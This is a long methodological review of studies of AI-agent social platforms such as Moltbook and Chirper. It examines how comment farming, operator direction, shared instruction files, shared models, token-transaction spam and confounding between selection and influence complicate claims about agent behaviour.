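The evidence on comment farming is much stronger because it doesn't depend on the coefficient of variation. In the first ten days of Li's data, four accounts wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments (32.4%). Of their comments with usable timestamps, 99.8% came on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

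Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts. That is likely, though separate programs watching the same list of new posts could also comment within seconds of each other. Either way, it would be a serious mistake to treat the comments as the independent choices of thousands of agents. A dataset's end date also makes a large difference. Eziz's data stop on 4 February and miss the flood, while Li's first dataset ends on the day it happened.

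Common ownership can affect studies of agents as well as studies of comments. Agents with the same owner may have the same model, similar descriptions and the same purpose, so their behaviour may be correlated. With Wiz's figure of 88 agents per owner and a correlation of 0.1 between agents of the same owner, the design effect is

1 + (88 − 1) × 0.1 = 9.7

A sample of 8,800 agents from 100 owners would then provide about as much information as 907 independent agents. Adding more agents from the same owners could not raise this figure above 1,000.

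The problem may be smaller among agents that post, since Wiz's figure counts registered agents. Li's ten-day dataset has 22,020 posting agents, and Li identified 18,651 owner accounts. If these accounts own those agents, each has 1.2 agents on average. If the agents were spread evenly across owners, the design effect would be 1.02.

But the average number of agents per owner can be low even when one person owns many of them. If 500 of 1,000 agents each have a different owner and the other 500 all belong to one person, the average is about two agents per owner. With the same correlation of 0.1, the design effect is about 26, so the 1,000 agents provide as much information about the average agent as 39 independent ones. A researcher would learn more by discarding that person's 500 agents and keeping the rest.

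Some groups of Moltbook accounts may be fleets run by one person. Price and colleagues examined the 100 agents with the strongest ties through shared communities and found a tight cluster of 14 that existed to promote the cryptocurrency Nano, with names such as XNO_Scout. Li found 167 agents whose names were variants of "coalition_node". Similar names don't prove common ownership, but researchers who ignore the possibility could mistake one person's fleet for a community that agents had formed.

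Moltbook publicly displays the X account that claimed each agent, so researchers can cluster standard errors by owner. This method still counts a person with several X accounts as several owners. About 31% of the owner accounts in Li's data had no followers, so some of them may exist only to claim agents.

### The agent-user problem

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue in *Behind the Prompt* that better detectors wouldn't solve the attribution problem. Their field is information retrieval, where search engines learn from users' clicks and votes on the assumption that these actions reveal what the user wants. When the user is an agent with private instructions, its actions may instead reveal what its operator wants. They call this the agent-user problem.

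In one model, each post has a hidden value *z*, which is 0 if the agent acted autonomously and 1 if a human directed it. Human involvement actually ranges from vague guidance to exact dictation, but the model covers only the two extremes. An observer sees the post's text, time, community, votes and replies. For any autonomous post, an operator could have written an instruction that would produce the same result, such as "write about this topic, in this community's style, at about this time". Since the observer can't see whether such an instruction exists, both values of *z* fit the same evidence.

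Zerhoudi and colleagues call this a conjecture, and it is plausible if it means that a post can't *prove* autonomy. A post can still make one explanation more likely than the other. Suppose that humans direct half of all posts, and that 4% of the directed posts promote a certain coin but only 0.5% of the autonomous ones do. The probability that a human directed a post promoting the coin is then 4 / 4.5, or 89%. But nobody knows these percentages for Moltbook, because estimating them would require posts whose value of *z* is known.

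The paper allows that response speed can be partial evidence of autonomy, since an agent that responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction is more likely to be acting on its own. Eziz found a median reply time of 4.55 seconds among Moltbook comments that received a direct reply, which is too quick for a person to read each comment and dictate an answer. But fast replies do not rule out human direction, because an operator could have told the agent in advance to answer every comment with an advertisement.

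Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents. They ranked the agents by five signals, including reputation, a verified email address and a link to an owner, and compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. In the bottom group, 52% of agents had been active only once, compared with 18% in the top group. The two groups behave differently, but a verified email address doesn't show who decides what an agent posts. They also cite the top group's greater number of upvotes as independent support for the ranking, although reputation, one of the five signals, presumably depends on upvotes.

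One of their results also casts doubt on Li's timing rule. The lower-ranked agents posted more regularly than the higher-ranked ones and were less likely to have a verified email address or an owner. If the paper calculates burstiness in the usual way, its averages correspond to coefficients of variation of about 0.50 for the lower-ranked agents and 0.95 for the higher-ranked ones. Li's cutoff would therefore put the typical low-ranked agent close to the autonomous group, although this pattern fits simple scripts at least as well as autonomous agents.

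### What would verify autonomy

There are currently no error rates for using the coefficient of variation to tell prompted agents from unprompted ones. A controlled test on Moltbook would be a good start, and Li recommends something similar. Researchers could run 100 agents there, leave 50 alone, prompt the other 50 at recorded times, and measure how often the coefficient of variation identified each group correctly. The error rates might not hold for other operators, who could prompt their agents differently.

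Disclosure would help with agents the researchers don't run. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that a platform could partly solve the attribution problem by publishing agents' system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives. Published prompts would reveal an instruction to promote a coin, but not a message the operator sent later. To detect an operator directing an agent live, researchers need a timestamped log of everything the model received and assurance that every post came from the model.

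On Moltbook, a log of everything an agent read would have to come from the operator's own computer, and the operator could alter it. A platform that runs the agents itself, like Chirper, could keep the log out of the operator's reach. If the log contained no messages from the operator after set-up, and no text that the operator had planted elsewhere for the agent to read, then nobody had directed the agent's posts as it ran. The log would still contain the original description of the agent, and researchers could replay the agent's decisions with a different description to see how much the original had influenced them.

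## Shared models and shared instructions

Agents could act alike without having influenced each other, because they may run the same model or follow the same instruction file. Even a complete log showing that nobody had directed any agent after set-up would not rule this out.

Suppose 1,000 agents each post once a day and never read each other's posts. On Monday, an ordinary day, about 20 of them write about dreams. On Tuesday, the platform adds a line to its instruction file suggesting that agents describe a dream, and about 300 do. Because the agents wake at different times, the posts build up over the day, as they would if the topic were spreading from agent to agent. But removing any one agent would not have changed what the others wrote.

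The new line also makes the agents' choices correlate. If the file contains it on half of all days, the chance that an agent writes about dreams averages 16%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points between days. The correlation between any two agents across days is then

0.14² / (0.16 × 0.84) ≈ 0.15

A researcher who knows when the shared instruction file changed can remove the correlation by comparing only days with the same version. A shared model is harder to account for, because researchers can't make a similar comparison when every agent runs on the same model.

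Removing humans can make this problem worse. People also respond to common causes, such as news stories, but their memories and temperaments differ. Two agents with the same model, settings and input have the same chance of writing any given reply. Different descriptions and memories make their inputs differ, but the agents may still have far more in common than people do.

The feed can also be a shared cause of similar behavior. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) points out that many independent agents reacting to the same prominent posts can look social without engaging with each other. For example, a post at the top of the feed might draw 200 similar replies from agents that read the post but none of the other replies.

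### Six changes to Moltbook's instruction files

On Moltbook, researchers can at least find out roughly when the files changed. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi and colleagues reconstructed the files' history from 41 copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. The copies, dated 30 January to 5 March 2026, include 27 of skill.md, 12 of heartbeat.md and two of rules.md, which limits what agents may do. By comparing successive copies, the researchers identified six changes. For each change, they compared the platform in the seven days before with the seven days after, except that the last change had only four days after it because their data end on 9 March.

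| Date (2026) | Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | None visible |
| 5 February | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Median time to a post's first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds |
| 8 February | Limits on new agents for their first 24 hours | New agents' first-day actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the "general" community | Crypto posts there fell by 83% |
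| 25 February | Agents must solve a puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following | Posts rose by 160%; the spam rate rose by 87% |
| About 1 March | Redesigned heartbeat checklist | Posts fell by 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints change behaviour immediately, whereas agents ignore softer guidance until it becomes a step in the checklist. But most of the effects in the table have other plausible explanations.

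The 88% fall applies only to new agents' first-day activity, which dropped from an average of 32.9 actions to 4.0. The new rules allowed them three posts, 20 comments and one new community. Their average number of posts barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.57, which is still above the limit of three. Either the site did not enforce that limit, or many agents first became active more than 24 hours after registering.

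Nearly all of the fall came from other actions, presumably comments, which dropped from 29.1 to 0.4 per agent. A limit of 20 comments can hardly explain this, because it doesn't affect agents that comment less than that. For the limit alone to produce an average of 0.4, at most 2% of new agents could have been reaching 20 comments before. They would have needed to make about 1,500 comments each on their first day to produce the old average, when the site supposedly allowed 100.

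A change in membership is a better explanation. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) reports that 73,750 agents posted for the first time on 9 February, the day after the new limits. On that day, 96% of all posts were token transactions, short pieces of code for claiming cryptocurrency. Agents that join to claim tokens have little reason to comment, so the average would have fallen even without a limit. The week before also included the comment flood of 5 February. To isolate the limit's effect, researchers could check whether many new agents stopped at exactly 20 comments.

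The ban on crypto promotion seems to have had a much smaller effect than the 83% fall in daily crypto posts suggests. Crypto posts in the general community fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which means other posts fell by 79%, from about 35,300 to 7,500 a day. Relative to those other posts, crypto posts fell by only 18%. The ban may have taken longer than the seven-day window to work, since the crypto share was down to 15.1% in the week before 25 February, but the share rebounded to 53.1% the following week.

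When the heartbeat interval fell from four hours to 30 minutes, agents could check the site eight times as often, yet first comments took longer to arrive. The share of posts with any comment also fell, from 90.1% to 32.0%. Zerhoudi and colleagues think agents produced more posts than they could comment on. Token transactions could also explain the fall, because only 8.2% of them received a comment in Ayan's data. If 90.1% of other posts still received comments, token transactions would have to make up 71% of all posts to bring the overall share down to 32.0%.

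The change of 25 February combined a puzzle with looser rules on following, so the data can't show which of them, if either, caused the surge in posts from 12,176 to 31,629 a day. Posts later fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day around the redesign of the checklist, which included an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while". But the surge may simply have been fading, since the lower figure is still well above the level before 25 February. The date of the redesign is also uncertain. Zerhoudi and colleagues place it at about 1 March but split their data at 5 March, when the archive first captured it. If 1 March is right, four of the seven days counted as "before" came after the redesign.

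Each of the six changes came within a week of another, so every comparison includes at least one other change. Zerhoudi and colleagues also had no comparison group, although some of the rules made one possible. The limits on new agents did not apply to established ones, and the crypto ban did not apply outside the general community. Comparing the affected group with the unaffected one would have removed the effect of anything that influenced both equally. Some edits probably did matter, but the percentages in the table don't measure how much.

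### Instruction-driven and model-driven behaviour

Zerhoudi and colleagues use the six changes to divide behaviour into two kinds. They classify posting volume, response speed, spam and upvoting as *instruction-driven* because these shifted when the files changed. *Model-driven* behaviour persisted through all six changes, and their examples are similar self-descriptions, a flattering tone, uniform vocabulary and authors who never return to their own threads.

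This division would be useful because a platform can rewrite its files but can't retrain its users' models. However, persistence is only indirect evidence that a behaviour comes from the model. A behaviour may persist because none of the six changes addressed it. It could also come from something else that stayed the same, such as the OpenClaw software, the agents' descriptions or the design of the site.

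The general community held 63.4% of all posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the instruction files, because "general" was the only community named in the posting examples in all 41 copies. This explanation is reasonable, but it attributes a persistent behaviour to an instruction that never changed, and under their own rule that behaviour would count as model-driven.

The paper also explains authors' absence from their own threads in two ways. One passage lists it as model-driven, while another attributes it to the lack of a step telling agents to check their posts for replies. The redesigned checklist made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, yet the share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. Four days may be too short for an effect to appear, but this result doesn't support the idea that agents do whatever becomes an explicit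 step. The evidence on upvoting is also thin, since the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8% after the new checklist told agents to upvote what they enjoyed.

The distinction between hard and soft instructions is also unclear. Moltbook's servers can enforce a limit on comments, but an agent can ignore an instruction not to post crypto, just as it can ignore advice to upvote good posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues still count the crypto ban as a hard constraint.

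Researchers can't attribute behaviour to models without knowing which model each agent runs on. Only 1.5% of Moltbook's agents name a model in their profiles, and 89% of those name Claude. The paper's observations on vocabulary are also qualitative, so nobody has measured whether the vocabulary stayed the same. Li and colleagues suggest that how an agent develops reflects its "underlying model or initial prompt". They infer this from the weak effects of feedback and interaction, which also can't show whether the model or the prompt was responsible.

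### Topic suggestions and "my human"

Moltbook's files also suggest topics. According to Li, whose timing study also examined content, skill.md invited agents to share something they had helped their human with, ask for advice on a tricky problem, or start a discussion about life as an agent. Of 226,938 posts from the first two weeks, 5,585 (2.46%) matched one of these suggestions:

- 3,110 posts (1.37%) discussed life as an AI.
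- 1,720 posts (0.76%) asked for advice on a tricky problem.
- 755 posts (0.33%) described helping a human.

The 2.46% could be higher or lower than the share of posts the suggestions caused, because language models may well write about being an AI without any prompting, and a suggestion can inspire posts that a search for matching phrases misses. The matching posts received 38.2 upvotes on average, compared with 7.7 for the rest. But Li classified 52.5% of the other posts as promotional and only 16.6% of the matching ones, so the suggested topics may have been popular mainly because so many of the other posts were advertising.

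The phrase "my human" was much more common than the suggestion about helping one's human. It appeared in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown, so most posts that used it can't have been among the 755 matches. Agents may have picked up the phrase from the file and used it elsewhere. They may also have learned it from each other, or the models may tend to write this way when addressed as someone's assistant.

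After the restart, the phrase appeared in 4.4% of posts, according to the revised version of Li's paper (the first version gave 7.0%). Li attributes the fall to a temporary disruption of the automated suggestions. However, agents could fetch the file again once the site was back, and the six changes Zerhoudi and colleagues list don't include the removal of topic suggestions.

Token transactions could have caused some of the fall by adding posts that never use the phrase. If they made up 74% of posts after the restart, the share of posts using the phrase would have dropped from 17.2% to 4.4% with no change in ordinary posts. It is hard to tell how far this applies to Li's data, because Li describes the dataset as complete up to 10 February, but Ayan counts 371,221 posts on 9 February alone, more than in Li's entire dataset.

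### Token transactions

Most posts on Moltbook in its first two months were token transactions rather than conversation. Ayan collected 2.19 million posts from 27 January to 29 March and classified 62.8% of them as token transactions. Most of these transactions followed a protocol called MBC-20, in which an agent posts a line of code with the name of a token and an amount. A program outside Moltbook reads the post and credits the agent with the tokens. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar share from other data, 57.2% of 1.04 million posts. The two studies' counts for 9 February differ by fewer than 100 posts out of about 356,000.

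This is probably the largest case on Moltbook of agents acting alike. A researcher who measured imitation by the similarity of posts would find that more than 100,000 agents had converged on almost the same text. But the text has to be nearly identical for the program to recognise it. Ayan reports that outside developers introduced the protocol and that it spread as operators configured their agents to use it. The similarity could therefore come from instructions written by people who had heard about the tokens elsewhere.

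The token traders were also mostly different agents from the ones that wrote ordinary posts. Of the agents that posted, 63.7% made only token transactions, 32.7% wrote only ordinary posts and 3.7% did both. Averages over all posts therefore describe neither group well. For example, 28% of all posts received a comment, compared with 61.3% of ordinary posts and 8.2% of token transactions.

Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities not meant for trading, and classified 305 as complaints, such as one about a feed that was "90% JSON blobs" (lines of code). They interpret the complaints as agents enforcing shared norms. The complaints are good evidence that agents responded to what other agents had posted, but they don't show that a norm had spread between them, because agents with similar models could have seen the same clutter and complained independently.

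Ayan also tested whether comments respond to the posts they appear under. Comments scored 0.182 on a measure of similarity in meaning with their own post and 0.117 with a randomly chosen one. But the random post usually came from a different community, and a comment about consciousness will resemble most posts in a community on consciousness. A better test would replace the random post with another post from the same community and day.

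### Tests that separate a shared cause from interaction

The most direct test would be to give some agents the instruction files but no feed. In the example about dreams, a researcher could run separate populations under four conditions, with these invented results:

| | No feed | Feed of other agents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| File without the suggestion | 2% write about dreams | 2% write about dreams |
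| File with the suggestion | 22% write about dreams | 30% write about dreams |

The file's suggestion adds 20 percentage points when agents can't read each other's posts and 28 when they can, so eight of the 28 points depend on the feed. Removing the feed also shortens the input, which could affect what a model writes. Replacing the feed with a fixed set of unrelated posts would be better.

The laboratory experiments by Usman and Williamson and by Zheng and colleagues both included control agents that wrote without reading each other. Agents that did read each other changed only slightly more than these controls. Neither study tested Moltbook's files, but both suggest that a researcher without such a control could attribute changes to interaction when they would have happened anyway.

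*Physics of Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 64 connected agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered questions over eight rounds. An "interaction-free" statistical model, which ignored the connections, predicted their answers with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, while the best model that included the connections reached at least 80%. This is decent evidence that the agents influenced each other, but finding out what they would have answered alone would require running them in isolation.

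Researchers could also vary the instructions at random. For example, Moltbook could give half of its agents the file with the line about dreams and the other half the old file. If agents with the old file also began to write about dreams, and nothing else had made the topic popular, they must have picked it up from the other agents. Comparing the two halves would then understate the line's total effect, because the line would have influenced both.

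Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week. All the agents had the same heartbeat file, a shared checklist, but they differed in personality file, model or operating rules. Among the agents with different personalities, average length ranged from 9 to 261 words per post or comment, so a shared checklist doesn't make all agents write alike. But each configuration had only one agent, so the study can't separate the effect of a configuration from chance or from what that agent happened to read.

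The comparison of models is also flawed because the agent running on Gemini was prompted to engage according to its personality file, while the agents on the four other models were prompted simply to engage with the platform. Comparisons among those four avoid this problem. The agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 stayed in the general community, while those on Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.6 Plus took part in five and six communities, respectively. If this pattern held for more agents, the crowding in the general community would depend on both the instructions and the model.

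Researchers can study the effect of the model by putting several models in one population and changing which model each agent runs on. Roytburg and Ippolito did this in 214 runs of a simulated social network in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026). They took personas from real Moltbook agents, including their names, profiles and some of their posts, and rotated five open models among them. Each run had 20, 30 or 40 agents and two, three or four models. Because the same persona ran on different models in different runs, they could separate the effect of the model from that of the persona.

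The model an agent ran on clearly affected how much attention it received. In runs with two or three models, agents on gpt-oss-20b received 1.42 times their proportional share of comments. When the rest of the population stayed the same, a persona received 8.9 comments per post on Magistral-Small and 11.5 on gpt-oss-20b. A classifier also identified an agent's model from its wording with 92% accuracy, but identified its persona with only 33% accuracy.

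Roytburg and Ippolito also report that the model matters more as the number of models grows. It explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post with two models, 15.6% with three and 31.7% with four, while the share explained by persona fell from 8.6% to 5.6%. However, the runs with four models always included both gpt-oss-20b, the most popular model, and Magistral-Small, the least popular, whereas only one of the ten possible pairs includes both. An analysis that also accounted for which other models were present explained 27.8% of the variation with two models and 26.7% with three. The apparent growth may therefore be due more to which models were included than to how many there were.

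When every agent in a population runs on the same model, the results can't show how models differ and may not hold for another model. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), agents played a cooperation game on a network of 625 positions, and the level of cooperation depended on which model they all ran on. Even modified versions of the same model produced different results.

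Shared models can also create the appearance of a community. Roytburg and Ippolito measured how often agents on one model commented on another's posts, relative to what random mixing would produce:

H = observed share of comments / expected share − 1

Agents running gpt-oss-20b commented on each other's posts an average of 44% more than expected (mean H = 0.44), although the prompts did not identify any agent's model. On Moltbook, where models are mostly hidden, a researcher might conclude that such a group had formed a community around a shared interest.

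## Telling selection from social influence among agents

Connected agents tend to write alike, and a shared model is only one possible reason. Suppose one agent on Chirper follows another and both post mostly about cats. *Selection* means the follower chose the account because both already wrote about cats. *Social influence* means the follower took up cats because of what it read there. Changing one agent's posts will also change its followers' posts if influence is at work, but not if there is only selection.

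Two papers on Chirper report both selection and social influence among agents, while a study of Moltbook reports hardly any influence. None of the three studies was an experiment.

### Why observation can't usually separate them

In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) consider two friends, Joey and Ian. Joey jumps off a bridge, and then Ian does. Joey may have inspired Ian, or they may have become friends because both enjoy thrills. If nobody recorded their taste for thrills, data on who jumped and when generally can't show which explanation is right.

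Agents can produce the same ambiguity. Suppose half the agents on a platform have a hidden interest in astronomy. They write about it in 60% of weeks, the others in 10%, and nothing an agent reads affects what it writes. Agents follow only agents of their own kind. If an agent's followee wrote about astronomy last week, the chance that the agent does so this week is 53%. If the followee didn't, it is 25%. The chances differ because the followee's post is evidence of what kind of agent the followee is, and its follower is the same kind.

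Controlling for the agent's own past posts doesn't solve the problem. Among agents that wrote about astronomy last week, the chances still differ, at 59% and 46%, depending on the followee's posts. A single week of posts only partly reveals the hidden interest, so the followee's posts still add information about it.

Shalizi and Thomas show that this holds generally. Adding a third person to the analysis doesn't help, nor does assuming that all the relationships between variables are linear. To identify influence, researchers need to observe either the traits that affect behaviour or the traits that affect who connects with whom, unless they make very strong assumptions about the form of those relationships.

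When an agent follows an account that doesn't follow it back, influence should run mainly from the followed account to the follower. But the association between them can be stronger in that direction even without influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks, each of 400 people who never influenced each other. In about 77% of the networks, the association was stronger in the direction that influence would predict, although an unbiased test would have found this only half the time.

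Influence can also make a trait look like a cause. In another of their simulations, people started with random choices and then copied their contacts, most of whom shared their trait. The trait came to predict the choices without causing any of them. So a researcher who finds that agents' descriptions predict their topics can't conclude that the descriptions produced those topics.

### Which traits remain hidden in agents

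Researchers can rarely measure every trait that matters when they study people. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) says that doing so generally takes a high degree of control over data collection and very rich, expensive data. It also describes *environmental confounding*, in which connected people share surroundings that affect them all.

For agents, the owner of a platform like Chirper could come much closer to a complete record. Outside researchers can't, and Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, describe several things on Chirper that could affect both ties and posts:

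- The platform draws on a large pool of model variants, so two agents may run on different models.
- A recommendation layer offers each agent a few candidate actions, such as an account to follow or posts to like, usually taken from recent activity.
- Each agent has a short text summary of its past encounters, which records roughly whether they went well.

Researchers can see an agent's description on Chirper, but not the model or the recommendations behind a particular follow. On Moltbook, they also cannot see the operator's private instructions.

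### Gendered language on Chirper

Fadaei and colleagues collected data on about 75,000 agents and more than 140 million posts from 1 May 2023 to 28 April 2024. They kept English-language agents with at least 100 posts, and only their original posts. This left 20,080 agents, 1.56 million posts and 824,505 follow ties.

They merged each agent's posts from a given week into one document and had GPT-4o mini score its language from 0 ("definitively male") to 100 ("definitively female"). As a check, they scored the tweets of 1,000 people of known gender, and the model classified 84% correctly. A document about a security plan and extreme sports scored 20, so the scores evidently depend on topic as well as style. Agents that take up each other's hobbies could therefore seem to take up each other's gendered language.

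In every week of the year, agents followed accounts with similar scores more often than chance would predict. To look for selection, Fadaei and colleagues modelled the odds that an agent would follow an account it didn't yet follow. The model included the overall rate of new follows, the tendency to follow back, and the gap between the two agents' scores. In the first eight weeks, a gap one standard deviation wider reduced the odds of a follow by 17.5% (an odds ratio of 0.825).

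The pattern did not last. The odds ratio was above 1 in weeks 9–16, but not significantly. In weeks 17–32 it was significantly above 1, meaning agents slightly favoured accounts with *different* scores. It fell below 1 again towards the end of the year.

The model leaves out shared topics, popularity and the gender that a user chose for the agent's profile. Agents that write about football may follow each other because they share that topic, and the topic could also explain their similar gender scores. The odds ratio therefore shows that agents with similar gender scores connected more often in the first weeks, but not that gendered language was the reason.

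### The test for influence

To look for influence, Fadaei and colleagues asked whether an agent's score moved towards the scores of the accounts it followed. They used this regression:

ΔX(i,t) = φ·X(i,t−1) + γ·F(i,t−1) + α(i) + τ(t) + ε(i,t)

- ΔX(i,t) is the change in agent i's score from week t−1 to week t.
- X(i,t−1) is the agent's own score in the week before. A negative φ means that unusually high or low scores tend to return towards the agent's normal level.
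- F(i,t−1) is the average score of the accounts the agent followed in the week before, and γ is the supposed influence of that average.
- α(i) is an *agent effect*, which absorbs any constant difference between this agent and others.
- τ(t) is a *week effect*, which absorbs anything that changed all agents' scores equally in that week.
- ε(i,t) is the remaining variation.

The agent effects remove some confounding. An agent whose description always gives it a feminine style doesn't create a false appearance of influence merely by following similar agents, because the regression measures how each agent departs from its own average.

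But agents and their followees may influence each other, and the same events may affect both. Fadaei and colleagues therefore also used an *instrumental variable*, something that shifts the supposed cause but has no other connection with the outcome. Their instrument was the average score of the followees' own followees, excluding accounts the agent followed directly. They predicted the followees' average from this instrument, then used the prediction in place of the actual average.

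The table gives the estimates in standard deviations. Fadaei and colleagues report significance levels instead of confidence intervals, so the last column shows what those levels imply about the intervals. For example, if an estimate of 0.25 has a p-value below 0.001, its 95% interval can't be wider than about 0.10 to 0.40.

| Weeks | Own past score (φ) | Followees' average (γ), ordinary regression | γ with the instrument | Implied 95% interval for γ with the instrument |
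|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | −1.83 | 0.03 | −0.07 | At least −0.15 to 0.01 |
| 9–16 | −1.76 | −0.02 | −0.79 | At least −1.73 to 0.15 |
| 17–24 | −2.56 | 0.00 | 0.12 | At least −0.02 to 0.26 |
| 25–32 | −0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 | At least −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 33–40 | −0.95 | 0.02 | 0.07 | At most 0.03 to 0.11 |
| 41–48 | −0.82 | 0.05 | 0.25 | At most 0.10 to 0.40 |
| 49–52 | −1.19 | 0.01 | 0.44 | At least −0.08 to 0.96 |

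With the instrument, influence is significant only in weeks 33–48. Fadaei and colleagues conclude that agents first chose similar neighbours and later adjusted to them. This is possible, but several features of the analysis could produce the same results without any influence.

### Could something else explain the Chirper estimates?

Week effects remove a shock only if it affects all agents equally, and a model update may reach only some of them. Suppose Chirper moves a group of agents that mostly follow each other to a new model whose language scores ten points higher. Half the group gets it in one week and the other half in the next. After the first week, the accounts these agents follow score five points higher on average. In the second week, the agents' own scores rise by five points on average. Other agents show neither increase, so the pattern looks just like influence with a week's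 delay.

The instrument doesn't solve this problem, because a model update can also affect the followees' followees. The instrument is also valid only if these more distant accounts affect an agent through the accounts it follows and in no other way. But Chirper's agents can search posts and see what is trending, so they may read the distant accounts directly. By the end of the year, an agent followed about 41 others on average, and those could together follow as many as 1,700 more. The average of so many accounts may mostly reflect activity across a whole region of the network.

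In weeks 41–48, the estimate with the instrument is five times the ordinary one. If shared causes had made the ordinary estimate too high, a good instrument should have made it smaller. The average document contained only about five posts, so noise in the weekly scores could have made the ordinary estimate too low. The estimate with the instrument may also reflect the shared causes more strongly. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations. In weeks 9–16, the instrument predicts the followees' average only weakly (an F statistic of 6.8, where researchers usually want at least 10), so the estimate that uses it is nearly worthless.

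Including both an agent's past score and an agent effect in the regression creates another bias, well known in short panels. The agent effect depends on the agent's average over only eight weeks, and that average includes the random variation in its past scores. If half of any departure from an agent's normal score persisted into the next week, the regression estimate would be only about 30%.

Some of this error spreads to γ if an agent's score and its followees' average are correlated. Suppose φ is too low by 0.2, and agents whose followees average one unit higher tend to score 0.1 units higher themselves. The regression would then show an influence of 0.02 even if there were none, the same as the ordinary estimate for weeks 33–40. The instrument can't correct this because it replaces only the followees' average, not the agent's own past score.

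Missing data may matter even more. The 20,080 agents produced documents in only 28% of the possible agent-weeks. Fadaei and colleagues filled each gap with the agent's previous score or, if it had none, with its next one. An agent that first posted in week 20 could therefore have its week-20 score counted in its followers' averages for week 10. If this agent had copied one of its followers, the regression could show the influence running the other way. The data also contain no unfollows, although Chirper's agents can unfollow, so some "followees" may be accounts that an agent had already unfollowed.

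### Which models produced the data?

The paper's appendix says Chirper "primarily used Claude 3.7" during the study period. That can't be right, because the data end in April 2024 and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025. The appendix also says Chirper moved from OpenAI's models to open-source ones around July 2023, but Claude isn't open-source. So it is uncertain which models wrote these posts.

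The move to new models in July 2023 fell in weeks 9–14, when the early preference for similar accounts disappeared. Fadaei and colleagues attribute the disappearance to the network's growing density, but the new models may instead have chosen accounts differently. The researchers acknowledge that a change of model could have affected language, ties and influence.

### Similarity that grows with time

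Hashemi and Macy studied Chirper over much the same year, using a broader measure of similarity. They used a language model to turn each post into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged each agent's lists. They compared agents by the *cosine similarity* of these averages, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

As evidence of selection, the paper reports that agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents. But its appendix calculates this figure by dividing an agent's average similarity to the accounts it follows by its average similarity to the accounts it doesn't follow. Average similarities of 0.191 and 0.100 would give a ratio of 1.91 regardless of how likely a follow was.

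Hashemi and Macy describe this as similarity at the time of the follow, which would rule out later influence. But the formula for an agent's average has no date in it. If the average covers the whole year, it includes posts written after the follow, so influence could have raised the ratio. Comparing only posts that both agents wrote before the follow would fix this.

The study's evidence for influence is that connected agents became about six times as similar over a year. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so their similarity must have started at no more than about 0.17. The increase also appeared among the 4,805 agents without descriptions. This is a useful check that a description isn't required, but these agents still have models, memories and recommendations in common.

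A more basic problem is that pairs connected for a year may not be typical of all pairs. Suppose 100 pairs connect, ten with a similarity of 0.60 and 90 with a similarity of 0.05. Their average similarity is 0.105. If only the ten similar pairs are still connected and active a year later, the average is 0.60, nearly six times higher, although no agent has changed. Real losses are probably less extreme, but they could explain part of the growth. Researchers could rule this out by following the same pairs throughout the year.

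Agents across the platform may also have become more alike, whether or not they were connected. Hashemi and Macy found that an AI-text detector recognised Chirper's posts more easily over time. They suggest that interaction had reinforced the agents' style, but a change of model could have had the same effect. Comparing connected and unconnected pairs over the same months would show how much of the growth in similarity was related to ties.

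They also found that posts resembled the agents' descriptions less and less, and took this as a sign that interaction was changing the agents. Again, new models could explain the change, as could memories that gradually filled with an agent's own earlier posts.

In another test, they predicted agents' attitudes towards humans and their political leaning, first from the agents' descriptions alone and then with their neighbours' posts and opinions added. The addition raised the F1 score from 80.1 to 83.3 for attitudes towards humans and from 64.2 to 69.2 for political leaning. This shows that neighbours' posts and opinions contain information about an agent, as they also would in the astronomy example, where nobody influenced anybody.

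The hashtag #AIRights began with a well-connected agent and reached 1,833 agents, while #KillAllHumans began with a marginal one and reached 91. Hashemi and Macy think the starting position may have helped #AIRights spread further. But use of both hashtags peaked in July 2023 and March 2024. Two separate chains of influence would be unlikely to peak in the same months by chance, so a common cause probably contributed. For the July peak, one possible cause is Chirper's change of models at about that time.

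Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive rather than causal and say that establishing the mechanism would take experiments or similar designs. Their data show that connected agents were similar, but how much of that similarity came from influence is unknown.

### Why the Moltbook study found almost no influence

Li and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their study of socialization on Moltbook. They define socialization as a change in an agent's behaviour that comes from sustained interaction with other agents. Their data run from the launch to 8 February 2026 and contain 290,251 posts and 1.84 million comments. Like Hashemi and Macy, they compared posts by cosine similarity, and they used it in three tests of individual agents:

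- *Drift.* For agents with at least ten posts, they compared the earlier half of the posts with the later half. Most agents changed little, and the most active changed least. The changes had no common direction and didn't bring agents closer to the platform's average.
- *Feedback.* In each run of ten posts, they took the three with the best scores from votes and the three with the worst. An agent that learned from votes would write its next ten posts more like the popular ones. On average, agents showed no such movement, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.
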